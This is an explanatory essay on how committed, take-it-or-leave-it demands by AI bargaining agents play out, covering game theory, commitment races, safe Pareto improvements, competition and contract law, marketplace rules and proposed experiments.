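Suppose two people can share $10, an even split would be fair, and one of them has committed to demanding $6. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that the other should accept with a probability just under 5/6, according to *ultimatum game*. The person demanding $6 would then get slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), which is no better than asking for a fair share. For a demand of $9, the acceptance probability would be just under 5/9.

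By the same rule, the car buyer should accept a committed demand slightly less often than the rate at which the seller breaks even. For a $9,800 demand, that rate is 56% if ordinary bargaining never fails.

| Committed price | Acceptance rate must stay below | Buyer's average gain under the rule | Buyer's gain if he always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,200 | 83% | $667 | $800 |
| $9,500 | 67% | $333 | $500 |
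| $9,800 | 56% | $111 | $200 |
| $9,990 | 50% | $5 | $10 |

Once the buyer faces a $9,800 demand, following the rule costs him about $89 on average. If the seller commits anyway, she still averages almost the $1,000 she would have made from an even split, while his average gain falls from $1,000 to $111, so he bears nearly all of the loss. The rule therefore helps him only if it deters her from committing.

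Refusing every unfair demand would deter the other side more strongly, but then two people whose ideas of a fair share differed by one cent would never make a deal. Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that any way of dividing gains either wastes some of them or gives someone a reason to lie about what they want.

People already refuse low offers often enough to make them less profitable than an even split. In one set of results that *ultimatum game* cites, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers from a total of $10, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer facing them would average $4.80 by offering half, only slightly less ($4.74) by keeping $6, $3.15 by keeping $7 and $1.80 by keeping $9.

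### Where refusal stops working

A minority of buyers who always give in can undo the rule. If 20% of buyers always pay $9,800, the rest have to accept less than 44% of the time to keep the overall rate below 56%. If more than 56% always pay, the others can't make the demand unprofitable even by refusing every time. A buyer who needs only one car has little reason to refuse, since refusing costs him money and mostly benefits later buyers.

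The seller may also be able to sell to someone else. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, warns that the refuser has to take the other side's opportunities into account. Suppose finding another buyer costs a refused seller $100, and an ordinary sale would still gain her $1,000. She can then keep asking for $9,800 until someone pays, and she comes out ahead if more than one buyer in nine accepts, so a buyer who accepts 55% of the time wouldn't deter her.

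Another difficulty is that the parties may honestly disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome. If the seller sincerely thinks $9,200 is fair and the buyer thinks $9,000 is, Yudkowsky's rule makes the buyer refuse at least one time in six, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later formal version of the idea, gives each player its own set of outcomes that it considers fair, which describes the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

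Such disagreements occur in the laboratory. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reviews experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues in which pairs of people negotiated how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Typically, one person's tickets could win $20 and the other's $5. They could split the tickets evenly, or give 80 to the person with the smaller prize so that both expected to win the same amount. Between 8% and 33% of negotiations failed. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when it wasn't public who knew what.

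Finally, the seller has to believe that the buyer will refuse. Once her agent is bound, the buyer does better to take the $200, so he has to commit to his policy of refusing too. She can't tell from a single negotiation whether he accepts 55% of the time or always. An operator selling thousands of cars can measure how often buyers accept overall, but a private seller has to trust what she hears about them.

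Yudkowsky's answer comes from a decision theory in which an agent considers how others will respond to predictions of its behaviour. If sellers can predict that the buyer always accepts, his policy encourages them to make harsh demands. The rule therefore applies even to a robot designed so that it cannot lower its demand. Otherwise people would have a reason to build such robots. But *ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has formally derived this solution from a plausible theory.

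### When both sides can commit

Suppose two parties are dividing 100. Each can stay flexible or bind itself to demand 60, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. In each cell, the row party's gain comes first.

| | Other stays flexible | Other is bound to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 |
| **Bind to 60** | 60 / 40 | 0 / 0 |

As in the game between the car's buyer and seller, there are two stable outcomes where one party holds firm and the other gives way. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each party commits with the same probability, p. Committing earns 60(1 − p) on average, and staying flexible earns 50(1 − p) + 40p. These are equal when p is 0.2.

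Both parties are then flexible in 64% of negotiations, one takes 60 in 32%, and the remaining 4% fail. Each party therefore expects 48, less than the 50 it would get if neither could commit. Larger demands make the outcome much worse.

| Demand | Chance that each party commits | Each party's average gain | Deals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 48 | 4% |
| 75 | 50% | 37.5 | 25% |
| 90 | 80% | 18 | 64% |

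A party that stays flexible when facing a demand for 90 gets only 10, so it risks little by making its own commitment and betting that the other side won't. Nearly everyone then commits, and most deals fail. If only one party can commit, it gets the 60 or 90 it demands every time from a counterparty that cares only about its own gain. Commitment therefore reliably shifts money to one side only when that side is better able to commit. When both can commit equally well, some deals are still lopsided, but both sides lose on average.

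Roth used a similar two-by-two game to explain why his lottery-ticket negotiations failed. The game predicted failure rates close to those he had observed, though a later, more comprehensive experiment qualified the result.

Commitments can often be broken, but with a penalty. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, studied bargainers who each privately learn how large their penalty for backing down would be. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports that, surprisingly, every equilibrium of that model includes some chance of disagreement when a high penalty is unlikely. This is probably because each side expects the other to be able to back down, so each is tempted to try a commitment. Occasionally, both then find that the penalty for backing down is too high.

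### Waiting for the other side to give in

In the game above, a clash immediately ends the negotiation, but in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), the parties can keep waiting. Each party has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it never accepts less than its demand. A flexible party can imitate a stubborn one and give in later, but delay makes any deal worth less.

Suppose both sides demand 60, are equally impatient, and are equally likely to be stubborn. Each flexible side gives in at random, at a rate that makes the other just willing to keep waiting. The longer neither gives in, the more convinced each becomes that the other is stubborn, until both are certain and neither will give in after that. A flexible side can expect only 40, the same as if it had given in at the start, because delay uses up the rest of its gains.

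One side gains an advantage if it is more likely than the other to be stubborn. With chances of 20% and 5%, the side with the weaker reputation gives in at once 75% of the time. The flexible version of the stronger side then averages 55, and the weaker side still gets 40. The result is the same with chances of 4% and 1%, because only the ratio matters in this example. So an operator that has proved a few of its agents are bound could gain even from its flexible agents, as long as counterparties can't tell which are which.

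A smaller demand also makes a party stronger. If each side has a 5% chance of being stubborn, and one demands 55 out of 100 while the other demands 60, the side demanding 60 gives in at once 28% of the time. If the side demanding 55 is actually flexible, it gets 44 on average, instead of the 40 it would get by also demanding 60. Abreu and Gul find that when bargainers can choose among many demands and stubbornness becomes very rare, delay disappears and patience determines the shares. A party twice as impatient as the other gets a third of the total.

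*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) tested this model in the laboratory. Participants imitated stubborn bargainers, although some made concessions in their opening demands. This supports Abreu and Gul's account of how reputations form, but imitators can still give in, so the participants weren't necessarily committed.

*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models two sides that initially bind themselves to incompatible offers and reach a deal when one commitment happens to lapse. In this model, the terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. An agent bound for an hour should therefore extract less than one bound for a month, even if both are equally firm while the commitment lasts.

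### Racing to commit first

If the first party to commit gets the larger share, both parties have a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that care only about the future consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment if resisting would leave it worse off. It also makes harsh demands of anyone it expects to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have done.

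Committing first helps only if the other side knows about the commitment before making its own. A seller who commits on Monday gains nothing from her head start if the buyer commits on Tuesday without having heard about it.

The danger is that agents will commit before they have thought carefully. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying but disagree about which demands are reasonable. Suppose they are dividing 100 hours of computing time, of which the first can use at most 50. One standard, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives each 50 hours. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first receives about 33 hours and the second about 67. If each is bound to the standard that favours it, they demand about 117 hours in total and each regards the other as a bully.

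Kokotajlo acknowledges that people rarely get into such fights. He replies that an AI could commit just by changing its code, could more easily convince others that it had committed, and might be less deterred by retaliation or damage to its reputation. He wasn't certain the problem was big.

Whether more capable agents would avoid these races is disputed. Yudkowsky's refusal rule is meant to remove the reward for committing first. If an agent that binds itself to demand $9 earns less than $5 on average, it gains nothing by rushing to commit. But the rule deters only agents that expect refusal. An agent that commits without considering how others will respond can still start a damaging conflict.

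*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI would have plenty of time to think, because it needs to commit only before it looks at the other side's commitment. Each side would also choose a demand that limits the damage if the two demands overlap. In the post's example, both sides claim 51% of a pie and destroy part of each other's share when the claims conflict, so each ends up with 47%. Larger overlaps do more damage under the same formula, so two claims of 60% leave each side with 20%, and two claims of 67% leave them with nothing.

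The author later found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception that makes it give in to anyone who became immovable without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some damaging fights and seems not to encourage new ones, because the people it applies to didn't know about it. But if everyone reasoned this way, becoming immovable without looking would be advantageous after all, and the race would resume. One reader replied that refusing an immovable agent still discourages people from creating one. This works only if they can foresee the refusal.

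### Choosing not to look

An AI could try to avoid a clash by making its commitment depend on the other side's. For example, it could demand 60% but promise to retreat if it learns that the other side is also bound to 60%. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems, explains that an agent might not want to do this because anyone who knew about the promise could commit to 60% and wait for the agent to retreat. Two AIs might therefore both lock in unconditional demands and discover the clash only when they verify each other's commitments.

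DiGiovanni's model, which the group published in June 2026, has two phases. In the first, an agent can bind itself, prepare by thinking or by developing new ways to commit, and open or close the channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. Once both agents know which program the other will use, the programs negotiate. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other program will eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

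An agent might close its channel to protect itself while it prepares. Suppose a buyer wants his agent to use a careful bargaining program but can't yet prove that it will. The seller might lock in a price of $9,800 first, expecting him to hear about it and adapt. If he visibly stops receiving news of her commitments, she has less reason to lock in that price, because doing so can't influence him. But she might close her own channel for the same reason, and both could then lock in demands without seeing the other's, as in the two-sided game above.

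DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so the 4% failure rate in that game may be too low. If each side wrongly believes the other will stay flexible, both commit and every deal fails. The model leaves out reputation and hidden information, and it assumes agents make only fully believable commitments.

Hidden information is another obstacle, because a buyer who reveals his limit to show that a deal is possible invites the seller to charge almost that much. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) proved that agents can avoid this if they can make suitable commitments. Each agent reveals its secret only if the other's program is bound to use it in an agreed way. The agents can then reach deals that waste nothing, although the shares may be very unequal, as with Tennenholtz's readable programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton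 noted that systems at the time couldn't make such commitments.

### Making a clash less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. It is meant to reduce the damage when bargaining fails, without changing anyone's demands.

Suppose two companies' agents are dividing 100 in licence fees, and each may be bound to demand 60. If both are bound, a lawsuit consumes the whole 100. The companies could agree beforehand that, in that case, each will take 40 and the remaining 20 will go to charity. Each would then get what it would have got by conceding, instead of nothing.

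The arrangement doesn't make the shares equal. A flexible company facing a bound one still gets 40 while the other gets 60. If one agent is bound to 80 and the other to 50, each gets what it would have got by conceding, which is 50 for the first and 20 for the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards this as an advantage, because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair and neither loses bargaining power by taking part. For the same reason, a safe Pareto improvement doesn't protect a car buyer who would have paid $9,800 anyway.

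The arrangement can also backfire by encouraging companies to commit. In the two-sided game, if each company still commits 20% of the time, the fallback raises its average gain from 48 to 49.6. But committing now carries almost no risk, because a bound company that meets another bound one gets 40, the same as if it had stayed flexible. In the symmetric equilibrium, both companies always commit and each gets 40, which is less than the 48 it would average without the fallback.

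The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers two conditions for keeping demands the same. Under the weaker one, a company must make the same demand whether or not the other company takes part. Under the stronger one, it must make the demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other wouldn't take part. A company that always demands 60, but would have demanded only 50 without the hope of a fallback, meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. The group hasn't settled whether the stronger condition is necessary.

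The parties may also disagree about which fallback to use. Each company might want to keep the spare 20 for itself instead of giving it to charity. The group cites a 2024 proof that agents can each prefer to use the same safe Pareto improvement, but the proof assumes that the agents hold certain beliefs and can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances.

The group expects advanced AIs to use such arrangements by default, but worries that a hasty commitment could rule them out. In April 2026, it was planning to test whether AI models endorse commitments that could do this. It had found informally that models at the time were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material.

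## What can law and marketplace rules do about it?

A seller who binds her agent to $9,800 and says so honestly usually breaks no law. Shops make the same kind of commitment with every price tag. Until the early twentieth century, most retailers haggled with each customer, according to the history in MacKay and Weinstein's *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*. Price cards then gave everyone the same take-it-or-leave-it price and made shops much easier to compare, and intense price cutting followed. A firm price that everyone can see may help buyers, so a general ban on commitment could hurt them.

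### Why competition law rarely applies

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms and the abuse of a dominant position. In the Colgate case of 1919, the US Supreme Court said that a trader may announce in advance the circumstances in which he will refuse to sell. In 2004 the Court called collusion the "supreme evil of antitrust" (quoted in Sethi 2026, *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*), but in the same decision it said that a monopolist doesn't break the law just by charging monopoly prices. European law does forbid dominant firms from imposing unfair prices, but that rule doesn't cover someone selling one used car, because they aren't dominant.

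MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that antitrust law doesn't cover the high prices that a fast, committed algorithm can produce. American law bans price fixing only if firms have agreed to it. A firm that writes its own pricing rule and a rival that reacts to it can each pursue their own profit without an agreement. Predatory-pricing law doesn't apply either, because it covers prices below cost. If the effects that Brown and MacKay estimated for allergy drugs held for all personal care products, online shoppers would lose $300 million a year.

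Antitrust law may still be able to reach such conduct. The Federal Trade Commission's case over Amazon's Project Nessie relies on a broader ban on "unfair methods of competition", which doesn't require an agreement. The trial may show how far that ban applies to a single firm's pricing software.

Recent measures mostly deal with shared software or personal data:

- **RealPage.** The company sells software that landlords use to set rents. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop it from feeding competitors' current private data into its models, according to Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*. It wouldn't stop a landlord from committing to a rent.
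- **California.** A law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It also forbids coercing another firm into adopting the software's recommended price. A retailer that pushes up a rival's price with its own private algorithm would probably fall outside it.
- **New York.** Since November 2025, businesses have had to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This warns a buyer that the seller may have estimated his limit, but it doesn't tell him what others paid.

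### Regulating when and how firms set prices

MacKay and Weinstein reject price caps, which would need a large new bureaucracy and could cause shortages. They prefer requiring all firms in an affected market to change prices at the same time, perhaps once a day at 6 a.m. No firm could then undercut a slower rival before the rival could respond. The regulator would only have to check the timing of price changes, without inspecting anyone's algorithm.

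In the earlier example of coercive pricing, removing the fast firm's speed advantage brings both firms' prices close to the competitive level, even if that firm stays fully committed. So in this model, regulators could prevent most of the harm without finding out whether any firm is committed.

One objection to simultaneous pricing is that firms couldn't respond quickly to changes in supply and demand. MacKay and Weinstein suggest that a ride-hailing company could publish a schedule in advance, with different prices for different times of day. The schedule could account for rush hour but not a sudden storm. A more serious objection is that it might make collusion easier, since firms can readily monitor a rival's price if it stays the same all day.

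Two petrol markets offer some evidence on rules that limit price changes. Austria has limited stations to one price increase a day since 2009, but they can cut prices at any time. Western Australia makes stations submit the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep it for 24 hours from 6 a.m. One study that MacKay and Weinstein cite found that prices fell in Austria and didn't change significantly in Western Australia. Another found that stations' margins in Western Australia rose substantially after the rule came in.

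I find this evidence less encouraging than they do. The Austrian rule still lets a fast station undercut a slow one, and coercive pricing relies on that threat. Western Australia's rule is closer to what they propose, and its results look worse.

Their alternative is to ban algorithms from using rivals' prices. Firms could still reprice at any time, using information such as their own stock and demand. But a regulator would have to inspect the algorithms, and firms that know less about the competition might charge more. The ban would also outlaw automatic price matching. In Brown and MacKay's model, the collusive price is the only equilibrium if one firm can instantly match its rival's price, so shoppers might lose less from that part of the ban than they expect.

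### When a court might undo the deal

None of these pricing rules would help the car buyer, who faces one seller and one demand. He would have to rely on contract law, which protects him mainly against threats, deception and grossly unfair terms.

A court can undo a contract for duress if one side made an improper threat that left the other with no reasonable alternative. Refusing to sell a car is not an improper threat, but threatening to break an existing contract can be. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier refused to deliver parts that a manufacturer needed for a navy contract unless the manufacturer agreed to a higher price. The manufacturer couldn't get the parts elsewhere in time, and New York's highest court found duress. An agent that made the same threat would expose its owner to the same claim, however firmly the owner had bound it to carry out the threat.

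Unconscionability usually requires both an unfair bargaining process and extremely one-sided terms. The buyer would struggle to show that the terms were extremely one-sided, because $9,800 is less than the $10,000 he would pay for an equivalent car elsewhere. American contract law also imposes a duty of good faith, but generally only after the parties have made a contract.

The law limits some commitments. Courts often refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than any loss it compensates, so they might not enforce the seller's $1,800 forfeit. But if software already holds the money and pays it out automatically, nobody has to ask a court to enforce it.

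A seller who falsely says that her software can't accept a lower price may be liable for misrepresentation. Stricter enforcement would protect buyers from such bluffs, but it would also make true claims easier to believe, which could make real commitments more effective.

### General Electric's firm offer

Labour law goes further, because American employers have a statutory duty to bargain in good faith with a recognised union. In 1960 General Electric researched what its workers wanted, decided what it considered fair, and presented this to the International Union of Electrical Workers as its full offer. The company promoted the offer heavily to employees and said it would change the terms only in response to new information. This approach became known as Boulwarism, after the company's vice president Lemuel Boulware. The union went on strike for about three weeks and then gave in.

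In 1969 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the company had bargained in bad faith. It ruled that an employer may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about his firmness that he is "himself unable to alter a position once taken". This closely matches Schelling's idea of commitment, since the publicity helped make it harder for the company to back down.

The court didn't ban firm offers, and under the statute, good faith doesn't require either side to make a concession. The judges also relied on other conduct, including the company's failure to give the union information and its attempts to deal with local branches separately. The case therefore doesn't show that firmness alone would have been unlawful. One judge partly dissented.

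An employer that sent an agent with an unchangeable wage offer to negotiate with a union could face a similar complaint. The employer might have to show that the union's arguments could still change the offer, which would defeat the purpose of binding the agent. The ruling doesn't protect a car buyer, or a worker who negotiates alone.

### Rules a marketplace could set

Online marketplaces can act without waiting for new laws, and they can target the conditions that make a commitment profitable.

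A marketplace could limit all sellers to the same repricing frequency. The limit would have to apply to everyone, because slowing down only one firm can make things worse. Brown and MacKay cite a study of a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer see and answer rivals' price changes quickly. The study found that this kind of imbalance raises prices.

European consumers can cancel most online purchases from businesses within 14 days. Suppose 70% of buyers accept the $9,800 demand, but 30% of those find a better price and cancel. Only 49% of buyers then keep the purchase, which is below the 56% the seller needs to break even. However, the right to cancel makes accepting less risky, so more buyers may accept at first. It also doesn't help buyers who can't find a better offer.

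A waiting period could apply to commitments too. If a price floor became binding only after it had been public for a day, the two sides could see that their demands conflicted in time to change them.

**Information about buyers.** If a marketplace hid buyers' identities and purchase histories, a committed seller would have to guess what each buyer would pay. In the earlier example, guessing roughly halved the seller's average gain and left buyers better off, but half the possible sales did not happen.

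**Information about commitments.** A marketplace could also refuse to certify price floors, so that a buyer has no proof that an offer is final. Hiding every commitment would be a mistake, because a buyer may need proof that the seller will honour a refund. The marketplace could certify only commitments that the other side can cancel, which would preserve refund guarantees but make price floors worthless. Software that learns only from prices could still respond to a committed rival.

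If a buyer's agent could check other sellers with almost no effort, the first seller could no longer charge extra for saving the buyer the trouble of looking elsewhere. Comparison is harder when shoppers see different prices for the same item. Manchon describes a test in which 437 volunteers bought groceries through Instacart, and the same eggs at one shop cost between $3.99 and $4.79. Instacart said the prices were randomised and used no personal data, and it ended its price tests within two weeks of the report.

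A shopping agent also needs access to the store. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that shops on its users' behalf, and a judge blocked the browser from Amazon's store. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned that order, reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, but the case continues. Even if Perplexity wins, users can't see which products their agent left out or whether a seller paid for a place on its list, as Manchon points out.

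Finding a better offer helps only if the buyer's agent will take it. An agent that earns a fee for each completed deal has a reason to accept $9,800. A marketplace could ban such fees and stop penalising agents for walking away, though some agents might then waste sellers' time by negotiating without intending to make a deal.

### Whether a marketplace would want these rules

A marketplace that makes its money from sellers may prefer to give some of them both faster pricing and the ability to commit. Brown and MacKay show that a platform that puts sellers' profits first gains by doing so. Competition weakens as a result, even though the platform never coordinates the sellers' prices. A platform that also sells its own goods has a reason to keep both advantages for itself.

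Platforms can also encourage price cuts by showing a seller's products to more shoppers if the seller lowers its price. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) showed in theory that such rules can greatly benefit consumers, even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. Their simulations with learning algorithms also suggested that platform design can benefit consumers.

Rules could also target the pricing tools themselves. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, a ready-made tit-for-tat rule raised prices, which suggests that a platform's default settings matter even when sellers can ignore them.

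Marketplace rules apply only within the marketplace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes shared environments, where organisations have agreed to common rules, from open ones, where no central authority governs the agents. A seller who can't certify her price floor on one site could publish her agent's code elsewhere and send buyers a link.

### What an agent owes the other side

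AI companies could also limit what their own agents do. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. Two people familiar with the company's thinking told the newspaper that it wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome (Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). Anthropic declined to comment.

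*The Art of the AI Deal* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also exploring "negotiation norms" for agents with conflicting goals. One idea was a document, signed by the user, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. If the other side could see it, this document might make a price limit more believable, as the board's instructions do in Schelling's example. Anthropic was also considering how often agents should check back with their users. Frequent contact would weaken the commitment, because the user could lower the limit at any time.

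Lawyers' rules allow a lot of hard bargaining. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid false statements of material fact, but under its commentary, statements about what a client would accept in a settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. An AI agent held to the same standard could still refuse every offer below $9,800, and might be allowed to bluff about its limit.

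Banning aggressive instructions might not change much either. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices swapped books through AI agents. Colliander reports that 201 people took part, with half the agents told to be ruthless and the other half told also to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to the more powerful Opus made about six times as much difference. The experiment did not test commitment, but it suggests that unequal access to good models may matter more than ruthless instructions.

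The researchers compared AI agents with human representatives, such as American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. They suggested that agents might need similar certification and a test of whether they understand what the client wants. In the book experiment, an agent's ranking of two books after a five-minute chat matched its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such duties would protect the agent's own client but wouldn't require a seller's agent to offer the buyer a better price.

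## What evidence would show that it works in real negotiations?

Rules against commitment make sense only if a binding demand earns more than ordinary bargaining does in real negotiations. The games researchers have used leave out much of what happens in a real sale, so the share of people who give in to such a demand may be quite different outside the laboratory.

### What the games leave out

| What a real negotiation adds | Likely effect on the yield rate | Reason |
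|---|---|---|
| Several issues | Up, but each deal brings in less | The buyer can accept the price and win something back on other terms |
| Private information | Either way | The seller may ask too much, but the buyer can't see how lopsided the deal is |
| Repeat dealings | Down at first, perhaps up later | Refusing may bring better terms next time, until experience shows that the agent never moves |
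| Renegotiation | Down | The buyer can refuse and wait for the seller to come back with a lower price |
| Outside options | Down | The buyer can go elsewhere |
| Human approval | Probably down | The buyer may reject a deal that his agent would take |
| Legal limits | Mostly down | The buyer may be able to cancel or challenge the deal |

Most of these directions come from reasoning, not measurement. For example, when a negotiation covers several issues, a seller's agent that can't go below $9,800 might still offer winter tyres and a longer guarantee. More buyers will accept with these extras, but if they cost the seller $400, her gain falls from $1,800 to $1,400 and her break-even yield rate rises from 56% to 71%. Terms can also change after the two sides agree. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of people negotiated a price and other terms, then an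 AI system asked what each wanted and proposed a new agreement, which they could adopt or reject.

Private information makes it harder for the seller to choose a demand, but it may also make the buyer less indignant. A buyer who doesn't know that the seller would take $8,000 can't tell that a price of $9,800 gives the seller nearly all the surplus. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports an experiment that used take-it-or-leave-it prices and varied what each side knew about the other's costs and values. Its finding suggests that the ultimatum game, in which both players know the total, overstates how often real buyers would reject a price because it seems unfair.

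The effect of outside options is better established. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, had students bargain over a shrinking sum. Some of their opponents were robots that always demanded 70%, and students could make the same demand to try to pass for a robot. When nobody could leave, 45% of the students' opening demands were exactly 70%. When either side could end the talks, with each then receiving a third of the sum, the figure fell to 13%. Some students left even when staying would have earned them more, so the option to leave did not increase the total gains.

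The evidence on human approval is indirect. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games with an AI that suggested trades, commented on the player's own ideas or traded for them. People often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to the kinds of trades people make without help. A buyer might do the same when his agent advises him to pay $9,800. The version that only made suggestions was preferred by 44% of participants, compared with 19% for the one that traded for them. Many buyers may therefore want to keep the final say.

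### The closest tests so far

*From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) tested what happens when the other side can see a fixed demand. One player demanded a share of 100 points and couldn't change it. A computer then decided at random whether the other player would see the demand. A player who saw it could accept or refuse, while one who didn't named their own demand. In that case, both players got nothing if the two demands totaled more than 100.

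When the other player had a 90% chance of seeing the demand, the first player asked for 58.6 points on average. Deals failed 22% of the time when the other player saw the demand and 43% of the time when they didn't. Chance decided who saw it, so differences in the demands can't explain the gap, although the players who didn't see it also had a harder task. If people mostly refused the higher demands, the visible ones still earned at most about 46 points on average, less than the 50 from an even split.

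In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena bargain over how to divide €12. In one version, the responder secretly set the lowest offer she would accept. In another, the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer, and the responder couldn't lower it. By the last round, responders who could show their minimum set it about €2.70 higher and earned about €2.30 more. But nobody demanded the €10 that theory predicts, and most asked for about half.

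Proposers who faced these visible minimums did not earn significantly less. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely, so the responders' extra money came largely from deals that would otherwise have failed. This gain doesn't count as value extraction because it didn't come at the proposers' expense. To show extraction, an experiment has to measure what both sides earn.

A test also has to assign at random which negotiators are bound, because people who choose to bind themselves may differ in other ways from people who don't. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, responders chose how much they would lose by backing down. Fewer than 40% fully bound themselves, and proposers conceded more to those who did.

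### A four-group experiment

A better test would use the same selling agent in every negotiation. The agent would always open at $9,800 and refuse the first three counteroffers. Researchers would randomly assign whether the code that executes the sale blocks any price below $9,800 and, separately, whether the buyer can check this. They would tell all buyers beforehand that the code blocks lower prices in half the negotiations, so nobody would be deceived and buyers who can't check would start with the same information.

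| | Buyer can check | Buyer can't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is bound to $9,800** | A full commitment | Stubbornness without proof |
| **Agent may concede after three refusals** | A high demand that the buyer knows is soft | Ordinary hard bargaining |

Each group answers a different question:

- **Bound, and the buyer can check.** This group shows what a credible commitment earns.
- **Bound, but the buyer can't check.** This shows what the agent earns just by never moving.
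- **Free, and the buyer can check.** Some buyers will pay $9,800 even though they know the agent could take less. They are responding to the high opening price or want to finish quickly, so their payments aren't evidence for commitment.
- **Free, but the buyer can't check.** This shows what the agent's skill and high opening price earn without any commitment.

Suppose the seller's average gains in these groups, in the same order, are $1,080, $800, $850 and $900. Being bound then raises the seller's gain by $230 when buyers can check and lowers it by $100 when they can't. Proof therefore contributes $330, the difference between these two effects. The seller's advantage over ordinary hard bargaining is only $180 ($1,080 minus $900). A free agent might do better with a lower opening price, so a fifth group should let it choose its own.

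The three scripted refusals provide another test, because bound and free agents behave identically until the fourth counteroffer. If more buyers accept early from an agent they know is bound than from one they know is free, only that knowledge can explain the difference. When buyers can't check whether an agent is bound, early acceptance rates should differ only by chance.

Researchers should record how often negotiations end in a deal and each side's share of the surplus, counting failed deals as zero. They should also ask buyers whether they think the agent could accept less, since a buyer who refuses the agent's offer may not have believed the proof that it couldn't.

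Later dealings matter because a seller can profit from the first sale but lose the customer. Suppose an ordinary customer returns once, and that second sale is worth $900 to the seller. The $180 advantage disappears if the commitment drives away an extra 20% of customers. The experiment should therefore let buyers return or switch to another seller, and tell some of them how earlier buyers fared.

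### People, agents and people with advisers

The experiment needs three versions, because people, AI agents and people with AI advisers may respond differently to the same proof.

If the buyers are people, they should see the same description of the seller in every condition of the experiment. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three and labelled each player as human or AI, although all were human. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. If an experiment on commitment labelled only the bound agents as AI, this penalty could hide a gain from commitment.

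With AI buyers, researchers have to check how each model interprets a commitment. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models treated other players' announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues also recorded each model's private plan before its announcement. A commitment experiment could similarly ask the buyer's agent, before it replies, whether it thinks the seller can back down.

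When a person has an AI adviser, researchers should record the AI's advice and the person's decision separately. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a buyer who refused to pay was following the advice or going against it.

### How many negotiations it would take

If one ordinary negotiation in ten fails, the $9,800 demand breaks even when 50% of buyers accept. Suppose the true yield rate is 60%, which would earn the seller $1,080 per buyer instead of $900. A standard test would allow a 5% chance of reporting a difference from 50% when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of independent negotiations it needs is

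n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit, split between rates that are too high and too low, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The calculation treats the 50% break-even rate as known. A sample of 194 could show that commitment is profitable, but not that buyers accept because the agent is bound. Showing that would require comparing groups, which takes more data.

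| Question | Independent negotiations needed |
|---|---|
| Is the yield rate 60% and not 50%? | 194 |
| Do 60% accept in one group and 50% in another? | 388 in each group |
| Does being bound raise acceptance by 10 points more when buyers can check? | About 780 in each of four groups |

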